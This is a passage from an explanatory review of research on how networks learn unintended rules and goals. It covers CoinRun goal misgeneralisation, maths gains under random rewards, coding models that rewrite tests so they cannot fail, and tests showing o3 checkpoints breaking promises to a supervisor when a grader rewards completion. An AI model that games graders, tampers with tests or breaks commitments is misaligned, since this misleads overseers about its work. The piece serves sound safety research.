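The model still learned tasks like the one about capitals, and at about the same time as the ordinary model. It averaged 19.5 per cent over 34 such tasks, and the ordinary model averaged 20.6 per cent. When none of the examples in the prompt shared the correct answer, it scored 22.1 per cent and the ordinary model scored 15.1 per cent. Part of the ordinary model's score apparently came from copying answers from the examples.

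Leaving out a third of the training signal could have weakened copying by itself, so Şahin and colleagues trained a control model with the same number of tokens left out at random. After 5,000 steps, the control model repeated random sequences with 93.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.7 per cent for the ordinary model and 13.3 per cent for the model without the incentive to copy. The drop in copying therefore depended on which tokens were left out rather than how many. The control run ended at that point, so it is unknown whether random omission would have affected the other tasks later in training.

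This is good evidence that such abilities can develop without the sudden formation of many induction heads. It doesn't show that they need no induction heads, because the intervention only weakened copying. A stronger version, which also left out tokens similar to ones already seen, cut copying by 89 per cent. Of the 24 tasks with a significant difference, that model did worse than the ordinary one on 17, but when no example shared the answer, it did better on 16 of 26. These mixed results are hard to interpret because the model had also lost more than half of its training signal.

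Promoting induction heads had a similar result. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) mixed short repeated sequences of random tokens into ordinary training text, keeping total computation the same. This made induction heads more active but did not consistently improve learning from examples. Disabling the strongest induction heads did more harm than disabling random ones, but the relative loss was largest in models trained only on natural text, so the increased activity had not made models depend more on these heads.

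### Gradual changes beneath the jump

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) investigated why induction heads form so abruptly. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of two labelled images followed by a third image of the same class as one of the first two. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the network had to find the matching image and copy its label. Accuracy stayed near 50 per cent for a long time, because the network had only learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence. Accuracy then jumped to 99.99 per cent.

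Their method, called clamping, supplies part of the computation in finished form from the first training step, and the network learns the rest. They used it to identify three components: the first layer has to link each label to the image before it, the induction head has to match the new image to the earlier one, and the head then has to copy the label to the output. Given any two components, the network learned the third along a fairly smooth curve, whereas with none supplied, the loss stayed flat and then dropped steeply.

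The reason is much the same as for the product of two weights in the XOR task, except that here three quantities have to grow instead of two. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) similarly found that movement in three directions in the space of possible weights accounted for the emergence of an induction head in a simplified transformer.

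Barez and colleagues instead attribute the sharp change to the combined effect of many heads that each develop gradually. Singh and colleagues found that the heads' contributions do add up, but a network with only one active head in its second layer still showed the jump, so the combined effect can't be the main explanation.

The extra heads made ablation a misleading test of how much the strongest head mattered. Disabling that head lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, although it could reach 98 per cent alone. The other heads together could also reach 98 per cent without it.

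Clamping also helped explain why some jumps came later than others. Adding image classes delayed the jump by slowing the matching component, while adding labels delayed it by slowing the copying component. In both cases, the total loss showed little more than a longer delay.

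## CoinRun: an agent that went right instead of fetching the coin

In the cases so far, a network produced answers, and it was unclear which rule it used to produce them. In reinforcement learning, a network (the agent) chooses actions, and training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. Researchers often describe such an agent as having learned a goal and the skill to pursue it. Just as a network can learn a rule that is only correlated with the intended one, an agent can learn a goal that is only correlated with the intended goal. Skilfully pursuing the wrong goal is called goal misgeneralisation.

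### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a side-scrolling video game. The agent starts on the left and has to dodge enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10, given for touching a coin, which also ends the level. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. The agents learned to reach it reliably. The researchers then placed the coin at random in new levels, so that in many of them "fetch the coin" and "go right" required different actions. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

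An agent that ignores the coin may still run into it. In a replication reported in *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that their agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 levels. A policy that picked at random between three rightward moves collected it in 55.50 per cent. With so many levels, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may only reflect that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

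Shah, Varma and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). They trained agents from ten seeds and then made the coin invisible, and the average reward stayed almost unchanged. In the original experiment, agents missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have weakly influenced them.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in a small share of the training levels. A share of 2 per cent improved the result greatly, and larger shares helped more. The size of the effect at 2 per cent is surprising, because an agent that just goes right would have lost little reward. If it missed about 41 per cent of moved coins, as in the replication, it would have missed fewer than one in a hundred of its training coins. The effect may be because an agent that misses a coin is stranded until the level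 times out after 1,000 steps, so these levels make up a larger share of its experience than of the levels it plays. Shah and colleagues found that spreading the training coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere.

The researchers tested agents after training, so their result would hold whether the reward rose suddenly or gradually during training. As long as every coin lay at the end of the level, a rising reward curve was consistent with an agent that sought the coin, one that went right, or one that headed for the wall.

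### Corners, colours and keys

Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in three other tasks.

| Task | Training | Test | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a coloured object | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Usually went to the gem |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chest |

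Varying the goal's position a little helped less in the cheese maze than in CoinRun. When the cheese could appear anywhere within a region around the corner, agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

The choice between line and gem had no correct answer, since each object matched the training target in one respect. Agents chose the object with the matching colour in 89 per cent of 102 cases, a preference that the training reward had not determined.

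In the last task, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Collecting keys was a good strategy while they were scarce, but half of them were useless in the test. Even in training, the goal of collecting keys did not perfectly match the reward.

### When training cannot separate two goals

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem formally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Let *U* be the training reward and *Ũ* some other goal. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) is optimal for a goal if no other policy achieves more of it on average. A training environment is ambiguous between *U* and *Ũ* if exactly the same policies are optimal for both under every condition used in training. The goals diverge substantially if, under some other condition, every policy optimal for *Ũ* does very badly on *U*.

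They prove that if a training method may produce any agent that is optimal under the training conditions, and the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and another goal, *Ũ*, the method may produce an agent that pursues *Ũ* elsewhere. The result also covers language models that can satisfy their grader in more than one way. The theorem does not give the probability of this outcome. Real training methods are more likely to produce some optimal policies than others, and the theorem does not identify which.

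Goals that conflict in only a few training levels can cause the same problem. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, assume that the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1 and that the two goals conflict in a share α of the training levels. A policy that follows the wrong goal everywhere then loses at most α in average reward. If training only gets within ε of the best possible average, it can't exclude this policy when α is no larger than ε. Held-out accuracy has the same weakness when conflict inputs are rare. But this argument also shows only that training can end with the wrong goal, and in CoinRun a very small loss of reward was enough to change what most agents learned.

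Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on levels where the agent's regret is high. Regret is the gap between the agent's reward and the best reward achievable in that level. An agent that always runs to the corner has high regret in mazes where the cheese is somewhere else, so an adversary that searches for high-regret levels will keep supplying those mazes. The researchers prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible also earns an average reward within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels.

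In the experiments, existing regret-based methods were better than ordinary training at preventing agents from learning the wrong goal, though not in every case. These methods don't require anyone to guess the wrong goal in advance, but the available training levels must include some where the intended and wrong goals conflict, and the reward on those levels must be correct. The original CoinRun training set had no such levels.

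### Telling goal failure from capability failure

An agent may do badly in a new setting because it is unable to cope with it. Shah and colleagues therefore define goal misgeneralisation by both capability and behaviour. In the test setting, the model must be capable of the intended goal but behave consistently with a different goal and not with the intended one. It is capable of a task if a little further training, or a suitable prompt, would make it do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing the corresponding task well.

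In one of their examples, the same agent failed in both ways. It had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order, and it had learned to follow a partner that took the right route. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a capability failure. When they gave it a partner that always took a wrong route, the agent followed skilfully and did far worse than a random policy, even though its inputs included the penalties it was collecting.

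In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues counted an agent that died or got stuck as a capability failure, and one that reached the end without the coin as a goal failure. Reaching the end does not show that the agent could have fetched the coin. The replication by Armstrong and colleagues provides better evidence. They used their company's own algorithm to derive two candidate rewards from images of the new levels, and a person picked the one that matched the coin. After 100,000 further training steps on that reward, compared with 200 million in ordinary training, the agent collected 71.70 per cent of the moved coins. The improvement suggests that much of the ability was already there, though the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins.

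Abdel Sadek and colleagues also score their agents on the wrong goal. A high score on the wrong goal and a low score on the intended one indicate a goal failure, while low scores on both indicate a lack of ability. This method works only if the tester already has a guess about what the wrong goal is.

Langosco and colleagues propose a more general test. They calculate how probable a recorded path would be for an agent seeking a goal, averaged over many possible goals. They then calculate how probable the same path would be for a simple device that reacts to whatever is in front of it, averaged over many possible devices. If the first probability is larger, the path counts as goal-directed.

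In a small grid world, paths that led to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The researchers wrote the policies behind these paths themselves, so the experiment tests the formula rather than any trained agent. The calculation becomes impractical in complex environments, and its result depends on which goals and devices the tester includes.

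### Whether the internals could have given a warning

A study of a CoinRun agent's internals appeared before anyone reported the test with moved coins. Agents of this kind have two outputs. The actor gives the probability of each action, and the agent chooses its moves from these probabilities. The critic estimates the reward still to come, which is used in training but not to choose moves.

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, found that coins raised the critic's estimate, while buzzsaws and enemies lowered it. To check their analysis, they edited the weights to make the agent blind to buzzsaws. The share of levels it lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, while its other failures hardly changed. When the buzzsaws were truly invisible, the unedited agent lost 32.20 per cent of levels to them, so the edited network must still have had other ways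 of detecting them.

The researchers who moved the coins later ran the same published network on their own levels, and it too went to the right-hand end unless it hit the coin by accident. It remained competent at the game, although their levels looked slightly different from those it had trained on. A reader of the results above could reasonably have concluded that the agent was after the coin.

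Hilton and colleagues did not report editing the agent so that it could not detect coins, which could have tested its goal on ordinary levels. If the edited agent had still run to the end as reliably as before, that would have meant the original agent was not steering by the coin.

Training on more levels also did not reveal that the agent had learned to go right instead of fetching the coin. Success on unseen levels rose from about 63 to 99 per cent as the number of training levels increased from 100 to 100,000. The extra levels had different layouts, but the coin was always at the end, so they improved the agent's skill without determining which goal it learned.

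Even a perfect reading of the critic would also have failed to identify the actor's goal. Langosco and colleagues compared their critic's estimates for 950 images with and without a visible coin. The coin made no discernible difference, but the estimate was much higher near the end of the level. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest estimate just before the wall, but the actor went straight through in all 114 cases. The critic's estimates therefore implied a goal of reaching the wall, which the actor did not pursue.

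*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined the actor in one of the original maze agents. During training, the cheese was always in one of the 25 squares at the top right. In about 5,000 new mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverged, the agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent. Three distances between landmarks in the maze predicted its choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for the length of the route.

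About halfway through the network, they found 11 channels, or grids of activations, that tracked the position of the cheese. Replacing these activations with ones from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Raising one of the 32,768 activations in that layer often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself redirected the agent more effectively, so other parts of the network were probably tracking it too.

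This is strong evidence that the agent used the cheese's position, but alone it would have been falsely reassuring, because the corner also attracted the agent. Mini and colleagues strengthened the corner's attraction by adding a pattern of activations, but subtracting the same pattern did not weaken it. They had chosen the network because they already knew it had learned the wrong goal, and they confirmed what the channels did by moving the cheese.

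Either method might have exposed the wrong goal earlier if someone had used it to check whether the actor's moves depended on the coin or the cheese. Deleting the object from the image and watching the agent would have been an easier check.

### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

Knowing that several goals fit the training reward does not tell developers which one to expect. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this in small mazes where the agent had to reach an object of a given colour and shape. Some agents trained on one target and others on two in succession. After training, each of the 108 agents in the main analysis faced all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, with 100 mazes per pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first.

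Nothing in training required these choices to be consistent, but they largely were. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to score each object for each agent. The scores predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs.

Shape usually mattered more than colour. In the earlier maze with the yellow gem, colour had mattered more, so neither result supports a general rule about which feature an agent will follow. The particular shape or colour also made a difference. Crosses influenced these agents' preferences most and black influenced them least.

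Preferences from the first stage often persisted through the second, even when the second target did not have the preferred feature. If the two targets shared a feature, the agent came to favour it more strongly and learned less about the second target's new features. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change the final preferences considerably. Two agents that perform well on the same final task may have different goals because of what they learned before it.

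Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. It represents the agent by a few numbers and simulates how the search for reward would change them at each stage of training. Its predictions were accurate even for kinds of training sequence they had not used to fit it. It is unknown whether anything similar would work outside small mazes, but a tester can use the approach before deployment to identify wrong goals the agent might have learned.

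### Is "goal" too strong a word?

One objection is that the word "goal" overstates what the CoinRun agent learned, which may be only a reflex to press right and to jump when something is in the way. The crude policy in the replication had no goal in any interesting sense, and it collected nearly as many coins. Running through a permeable wall is as consistent with a reflex as with a goal of moving right.

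Shah and colleagues avoid part of this objection, because their definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or desire anything. Under that definition, a goal is a summary of the agent's behaviour, and it is useful if it predicts what the agent will do in new situations. By that standard, "go right" was a better summary than "fetch the coin", whatever produced the behaviour.

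There is also evidence that the maze agents were not following a simple reflex. No fixed sequence of moves leads to the corner of every random maze, and changing one activation could redirect a whole route. The consistent choices Brown and Young measured are weaker evidence, since a collection of reflexes, each pulling the agent toward one colour or shape with a fixed strength, could also produce a consistent ranking. Mini and colleagues describe their agent as having several goals that depend on context, which is closer to a set of competing attractions than to a single aim.

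The distinction matters for safety because an agent that seeks an outcome may find a way round an obstacle that would stop an agent acting on reflex. To tell the two apart, a tester could build CoinRun levels where the only route to the right-hand end first leads left. An agent with a reflex to move right would stay pressed against the obstacle, while one that seeks the end of the level would turn back. The agent would need practice with leftward routes first, because otherwise getting stuck might only show that it had never learned to turn round.

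## Reinforcement learning on maths and code: scores that rise under faulty rewards

In CoinRun, the agents learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct. When developers use reinforcement learning to improve language models at maths and programming, the reward may be faulty. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several attempts at each problem, and a program called a grader scores them, either by comparing the final answer with a stored one or by running the code against tests. Scores can rise for reasons other than growing ability. Maths scores have risen when the grader assigned rewards at random, and code scores have risen because models tampered with the tests.

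### Maths scores under random rewards

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) credits Shao and colleagues with first showing, in 2025, that some models improve at maths even when the reward is random or wrong. In *Spurious Rewards*, they mainly tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model with 7 billion parameters, on 500 competition problems (MATH-500). Correct rewards raised its accuracy by about 29 percentage points, rewards for a particular wrong answer by about 24, and random rewards by about 21. Models from other families, including Llama 3 and OLMo 2, often gained little or nothing from the faulty rewards.

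*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) used three faulty rewards modelled on earlier ones. The random reward is 1 with probability 0.5, regardless of the answer. The inverted reward is 1 for every wrong answer and 0 for every right one. The third is 1 only when the answer matches a wrong answer that the model itself often gives. This third reward could still train a model to finish its answers in a readable format, since an unfinished answer matches nothing. The random reward's effect is the hardest to explain, because it can't train even that.

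### How a coin flip can change a model

*Reasoning or Memorization?* uses a training method called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If *k* of *n* answers earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each successful answer has an advantage of √((*n* − *k*)/*k*).

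Under random rewards, every answer is as likely to be pushed up as down, so the pushes should cancel on average. Shao and colleagues traced the imbalance to clipping, a limit on how far one round of updates can move the model. Let *r* be a token's new probability divided by its old one, *A* the advantage of the answer it belongs to, and ε a small number such as 0.2. Each token contributes

min(*rA*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · *A*)

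to the quantity that training increases. Once *r* exceeds 1 + ε, this expression stops pushing the token up but can still push it down. Once *r* falls below 1 − ε, it stops pushing the token down but can still push it up. Clipping therefore tends to return a token to its old probability from either side.

For a token that was already likely, only the lower limit can take effect. If its old probability was 0.9, the limits are 0.72 and 1.08, and no probability can reach 1.08, so the token can be corrected upward but never downward. A token that started at 0.1 has limits of 0.08 and 0.12 and can be corrected in either direction. Over many updates, the model becomes more likely to produce what it already tended to write. When Shao and colleagues removed the clipping, the reliable gain from random rewards disappeared.

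*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise concludes that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy (how widely it spreads probability over possible outputs), and that the model learns little from the rewards themselves. It also warns that a model can settle on a poor solution with low entropy. Clipping explains how random rewards can concentrate a model's probability on fewer outputs, but whether this raises accuracy depends on which outputs the model favoured before this training.

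### Good habits or remembered answers

One such inclination was to write out reasoning as program code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in about 65 per cent of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. After training with faulty rewards, it did so in more than 90 per cent. Shao and colleagues tested whether the habit mattered by asking for code in the prompt, without further training, and the model's accuracy rose. Random rewards would have nothing to amplify in a model family without such a useful habit, which would explain the uneven results.

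Correct rewards also seem to work partly by making existing abilities more reliable. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which RLVR made models more likely to solve a problem at the first try, but models without RLVR solved more problems when given many tries. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) found that 100 steps of training mostly improved success within a few tries, while the share of problems solved within many tries stayed flat. A model that solves a problem in 10 per cent of its attempts has a 99.9 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Raising its success rate to 80 per cent therefore greatly improves the usual score without enabling the model to solve any new problems.

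In *Steepest Paths First*, correct rewards did more than strengthen all of the model's habits equally. They moved probability towards right answers in particular, and a measure of how often the model gave a wrong answer it had favoured before training fell from 0.28 to 0.11. The same study rewarded another copy of the model for agreeing with its own most common answer. That copy collapsed onto single answers, but its average entropy per token barely changed and so did not reveal the collapse, because only a few tokens among many routine ones decided the answer.

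The other possible inclination was to recall memorised text. If Qwen2.5's pretraining text included MATH-500 questions and their solutions, becoming more committed could mean recalling them more reliably. *Reasoning or Memorization?* tested this by showing models the first 60 per cent of each question and asking them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for more than half of MATH-500, compared with about 4 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. It did so for none of the questions in a benchmark published after Qwen2.5. A model can't guess the exact wording and numbers of half a test set, so this is strong evidence of contamination, which means that test questions were in the training data.

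The researchers then generated long arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards improved accuracy consistently, while random and inverted rewards did not.

The results on the new problems rule out the idea that random rewards teach maths in general. They distinguish less clearly between memory and good working habits, because long calculations differ from competition problems in more than novelty, and a way of working that helps on one may not help on the other. New competition problems of the same style and difficulty as MATH-500 would make a better comparison. *Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that its training data were uncontaminated because none of the datasets were listed as sources for Qwen2.5-Math. That check is weaker than asking a model to complete the questions, since a dataset's problems may have been posted elsewhere on the web.

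*Spurious Rewards Paradox* examines the network's internals and attributes its switch to memory to two groups of layers, which it calls the functional anchor and the structural adapter. To pick out the remembered questions its analysis needs, it treats any question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. But questions that the model learned to solve by better reasoning would also go from wrong to right. The selection therefore assumes part of what the study sets out to explain, and the circuit it found could include some ordinary problem-solving.

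Even a gain from correct rewards can depend on the grader. Some graders reject right answers, for instance those written in an unexpected form. A model that learns the expected form will then score higher without solving any new problems. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* proposes rescoring the same generated answers with different graders, a check that takes little compute.

### Models that rewrote the tests

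In programming, a model may be able to interfere with the grader directly. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing the intended task. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard programming problems. An attempt earned 0.5 if the code compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models could change the function that ran the tests, though the prompt never suggested this. Successfully changing the tests earned the same reward as solving the problem.

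Both models went through three phases of training with all five seeds. For roughly the first ten steps, the models replaced the tests in many attempts, but the new tests still made real checks, and the models' own solutions failed them. Between about steps 10 and 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. They then went back to replacing the tests, this time with ones that could not fail, and successful hacking dominated the rest of training. The reward rose late, as it would have if the models had learned to program.

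Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to hacking because honest attempts earned too little reward. The advantage formula shows why this could matter. Suppose all 16 attempts at a problem compile and only one of them, a hack, passes the tests. Its advantage is √15, or about 3.9. If eight honest attempts also pass, the hack's advantage drops to √(7/9), or about 0.9. The hack's reward is the same in both cases, but training reinforces it less than a quarter as strongly in the second.

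Two experiments support the explanation. On easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini-instruct kept solving problems honestly, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which solved fewer of them, returned to hacking. Wu and Tang then kept these easier problems but limited how many correct attempts could contribute to each update. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, both models spent less time solving problems honestly before returning to hacking. The second experiment is better evidence because it changes the amount of reward from honest solutions without changing the problems.

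Wu and Tang also suggest that the honest phase taught the models what passing code looks like and so improved their later hacks. No experiment removed that phase to see whether the hacks got worse. The models may just have written, by chance, a test that could not fail, and training then reinforced it.

### An internal direction that separates hacked attempts

To look for signs of hacking in the models' activations, Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences, none about programming, that differed in whether someone took an illegitimate shortcut. They averaged the difference in activations over 60 pairs to get a direction in activation space, which correctly classified the other 20 pairs. They then scored each programming attempt by how far its activations lay along this direction.

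The average score on the shortcut direction stayed steady during training with protected tests, but rose with the hacking rate when the tests could be changed. A randomly chosen hacked attempt scored higher than a randomly chosen other attempt about 97 per cent of the time. Directions for wordiness, formality and code style did little better than chance, at 51 to 57 per cent. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked hacking less closely than the shortcut direction did.

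Wu and Tang infer that the models represent hacking mainly as opportunistic shortcut-taking. But hacked attempts, unlike honest ones, contain replacement tests, and the direction might respond to those. None of the three control directions tests for this. It would help to compare hacked attempts with honest ones in which the user had asked for tests, and to compare the early hacks that failed with the later ones that worked.

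They used the direction to reduce the reward for attempts with high shortcut scores. This suppressed hacking more robustly than removing the direction from the activations while the model was writing. The result is useful for training but is weak evidence about the mechanism, because penalising any reliable marker of hacking would discourage hacking. If the direction were an essential part of how the models hack, removing it should also have worked well.

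A simpler way to check whether a model has learned to program is to protect the tests from changes, so that only real solutions count. Wu and Tang measured programming ability this way, but left the tests open to changes when they measured hacking. The protected tests serve as conflict inputs, on which solving the problem and fooling the grader lead to different scores.

### Predicting when hacking takes over

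Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, asked whether developers could predict when hacking will take over. They defined its onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled attempts are hacks. Their data came from 325 runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems with two kinds of loophole.

Models that hacked often before training did not always reach the onset sooner, and some that rarely hacked at first learned to exploit the loophole during training and quickly came to rely on it. Changing the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of attempts per problem could also greatly shift the onset for the same starting model. More attempts per problem made the onset earlier. If 1 per cent of attempts are hacks, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one hack about 15 per cent of the time and a group of 64 about 47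 per cent, so larger groups give training more chances to reinforce the hack.

Deng and colleagues built a simulator that ignores the network's weights and tracks only the probabilities that an attempt at each problem will be correct, a hack or something else. At each step it simulates a batch of attempts, then updates the probabilities for those problems and others using patterns learned from real runs. After learning from ten runs of the smaller model, it predicted the onset for the larger one under eight training plans it had not seen. Its median prediction was off by 11.3 per cent on average, compared with 23.5 per cent for estimates from five real runs of each plan.

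For a developer who wants to stop training before hacking takes over, it matters more how early the onset could plausibly come than when it typically comes. The simulator was only slightly better than the five real runs at predicting this early onset, measured as the step by which a fifth of runs will have reached the onset. It also needs a detector for the hacks and reference runs with the same set of problems, so it can't be used to anticipate a loophole that nobody has noticed.

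Deng and colleagues used the simulator to search for a safer order of problems, and the order they chose let training run 96.6 per cent longer before hacking took over. Going from easy problems to hard ones made hacking worse. That fits Wu and Tang's explanation, because honest reward becomes scarce when the hard problems arrive, though the simulator does not establish the cause.

### A conflict test for reward-seeking

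A model may infer what its grader rewards and do that, which often means doing the task properly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and measures it by how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that has learned one trick for fooling one test may not be reward-seeking in this sense. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, a reward-seeking model behaves like one that follows the developers' intentions.

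Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model chooses what the grader rewards or what the user wants by training it to believe that the two conflict. The training used thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks describing a world in which, for example, graders give higher marks to one style of Python code. The documents described what was rewarded but never how AI models behaved, so the model could not just imitate behaviour it had read about. Stating the conflict in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may recognise this as a test and choose the user because it expects to be graded on that choice (see the section on alignment tests).

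Changing one belief was not enough. In preliminary experiments, the researchers used models that they had trained to please a known party, and the method failed to identify it. Told that European law required a certain style, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership concluded that the leadership must want that style too. Højmark and colleagues solved this by training two copies of each model on opposite conflicts. In one copy's documents the grader prefers style *f* and the users prefer the alternative, and in the other's the preferences are swapped. The measure is then

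gap = (rate of *f* when the grader prefers *f*) − (rate of *f* when the users prefer *f*).

A positive gap means the model favours the grader. A general preference for *f* raises both rates, so it cancels out. The model also can't be choosing *f* because it assumes users want whatever graders reward, since the documents describe users as wanting the opposite. With this version, each of the three models trained to please a known party showed the largest gaps in that party's favour on a set of short Python tasks.

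Højmark and colleagues applied the test to several checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew during the run, though more on some tasks than others. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

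In a further experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. In the documents, the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagreed, with one favouring honesty and the other favouring completion of the task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
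|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one or less honest, depending on what it believed the grader rewarded. If developers had tested the model only when it believed that graders reward honesty, they would have seen broken promises fall from 24 to 9 per cent and could have concluded that training had made it more trustworthy.

Counting how often the models mentioned graders would not have shown this change. In separate tests for reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints alike reasoned openly about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent.

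Another check used a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack its rewards. Its average gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary of the research, adds that a similarly trained version of Kimi K2.5 changed much less, which matched Redwood's view that this model had developed a weaker tendency to hack.

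The gap may widen because late checkpoints have had more experience with graders and connect documents about graders to their own situation more easily, even if the models were always equally willing to side with a grader they recognised. Comparisons between users and leadership can't exclude this explanation, because they don't involve graders. The researchers matched the documents for length, tone and variety, but they accept that some other difference might favour one party. The models also did not always recall the new beliefs during the tasks, so a small gap may mean that a model did not adopt the belief.

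The test also does not show why a model sides with its grader. The model may value approval for its own sake or expect approval to protect some other aim, and either motive would produce the same gap. The results apply to the coding tasks tested and to a model without the safety training that normally comes before release.

The trend may also be specific to some training runs. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. This is evidence against the idea that any amount of RLVR makes a model seek reward, but it does not contradict the o3 result, because it comes from a small training-course project on a different model with a different history of reinforcement learning.

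### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Researchers have begun to describe mathematically how a trait such as reward-seeking spreads. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* starts from the idea that training selects patterns of thought to the extent that they lead to reinforced behaviour. How common a pattern was at the start also matters.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For traits that stay fixed for each output, the equation sets the change in a trait's average level equal to the covariance between having the trait and growing in probability. A trait can therefore become more common without causing success. Suppose 20 per cent of a model's attempts mention the grader, and these succeed 60 per cent of the time while the others succeed 40 per cent of the time. If each update multiplies the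 weight of successful attempts by 1.1 and of failed ones by 0.9, about 65 per cent of attempts will mention the grader after 50 updates. When the study trained a simple simulated policy with GRPO, traits positively correlated with reward became more common, as the equation predicts, and negatively correlated traits became rarer.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a framework for measuring such pressures and tests it on real training runs. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, explores the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, reward-seeking could start out rarer and still dominate after training if the training was varied enough.

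As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each step of practice multiplies the odds of a trick that works in one environment by 1.04, and the odds of a general strategy by 1.02. After 1,000 steps in a single environment, the trick is far ahead. If the same 1,000 steps are spread over 20 environments, each environment's trick gets only 50 steps, and its odds grow about sevenfold. The general strategy benefits from all 1,000 steps, and its odds grow about 400 million times, so it could overtake the tricks even if it started out a million times rarer.

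The argument applies equally to good strategies that transfer, such as reading the instructions carefully or trying to do what the user wants, so variety alone gives reward-seeking no advantage over them. Reward-seeking has an advantage when graders make mistakes, because a model that aims for the grader's approval also collects the rewards given in error. When graders are accurate, both kinds of strategy earn the same reward, and which one spreads would depend on how common each was beforehand and how quickly the model learns it.

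When the coin was moved in some of CoinRun's training levels, it was no longer always at the right-hand end. More varied maths and coding problems can similarly stop a particular trick from reliably earning reward. However varied the problems are, though, satisfying the grader still earns reward in every environment where a grader assigns it.

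## Alignment tests: better conduct or better recognition of tests

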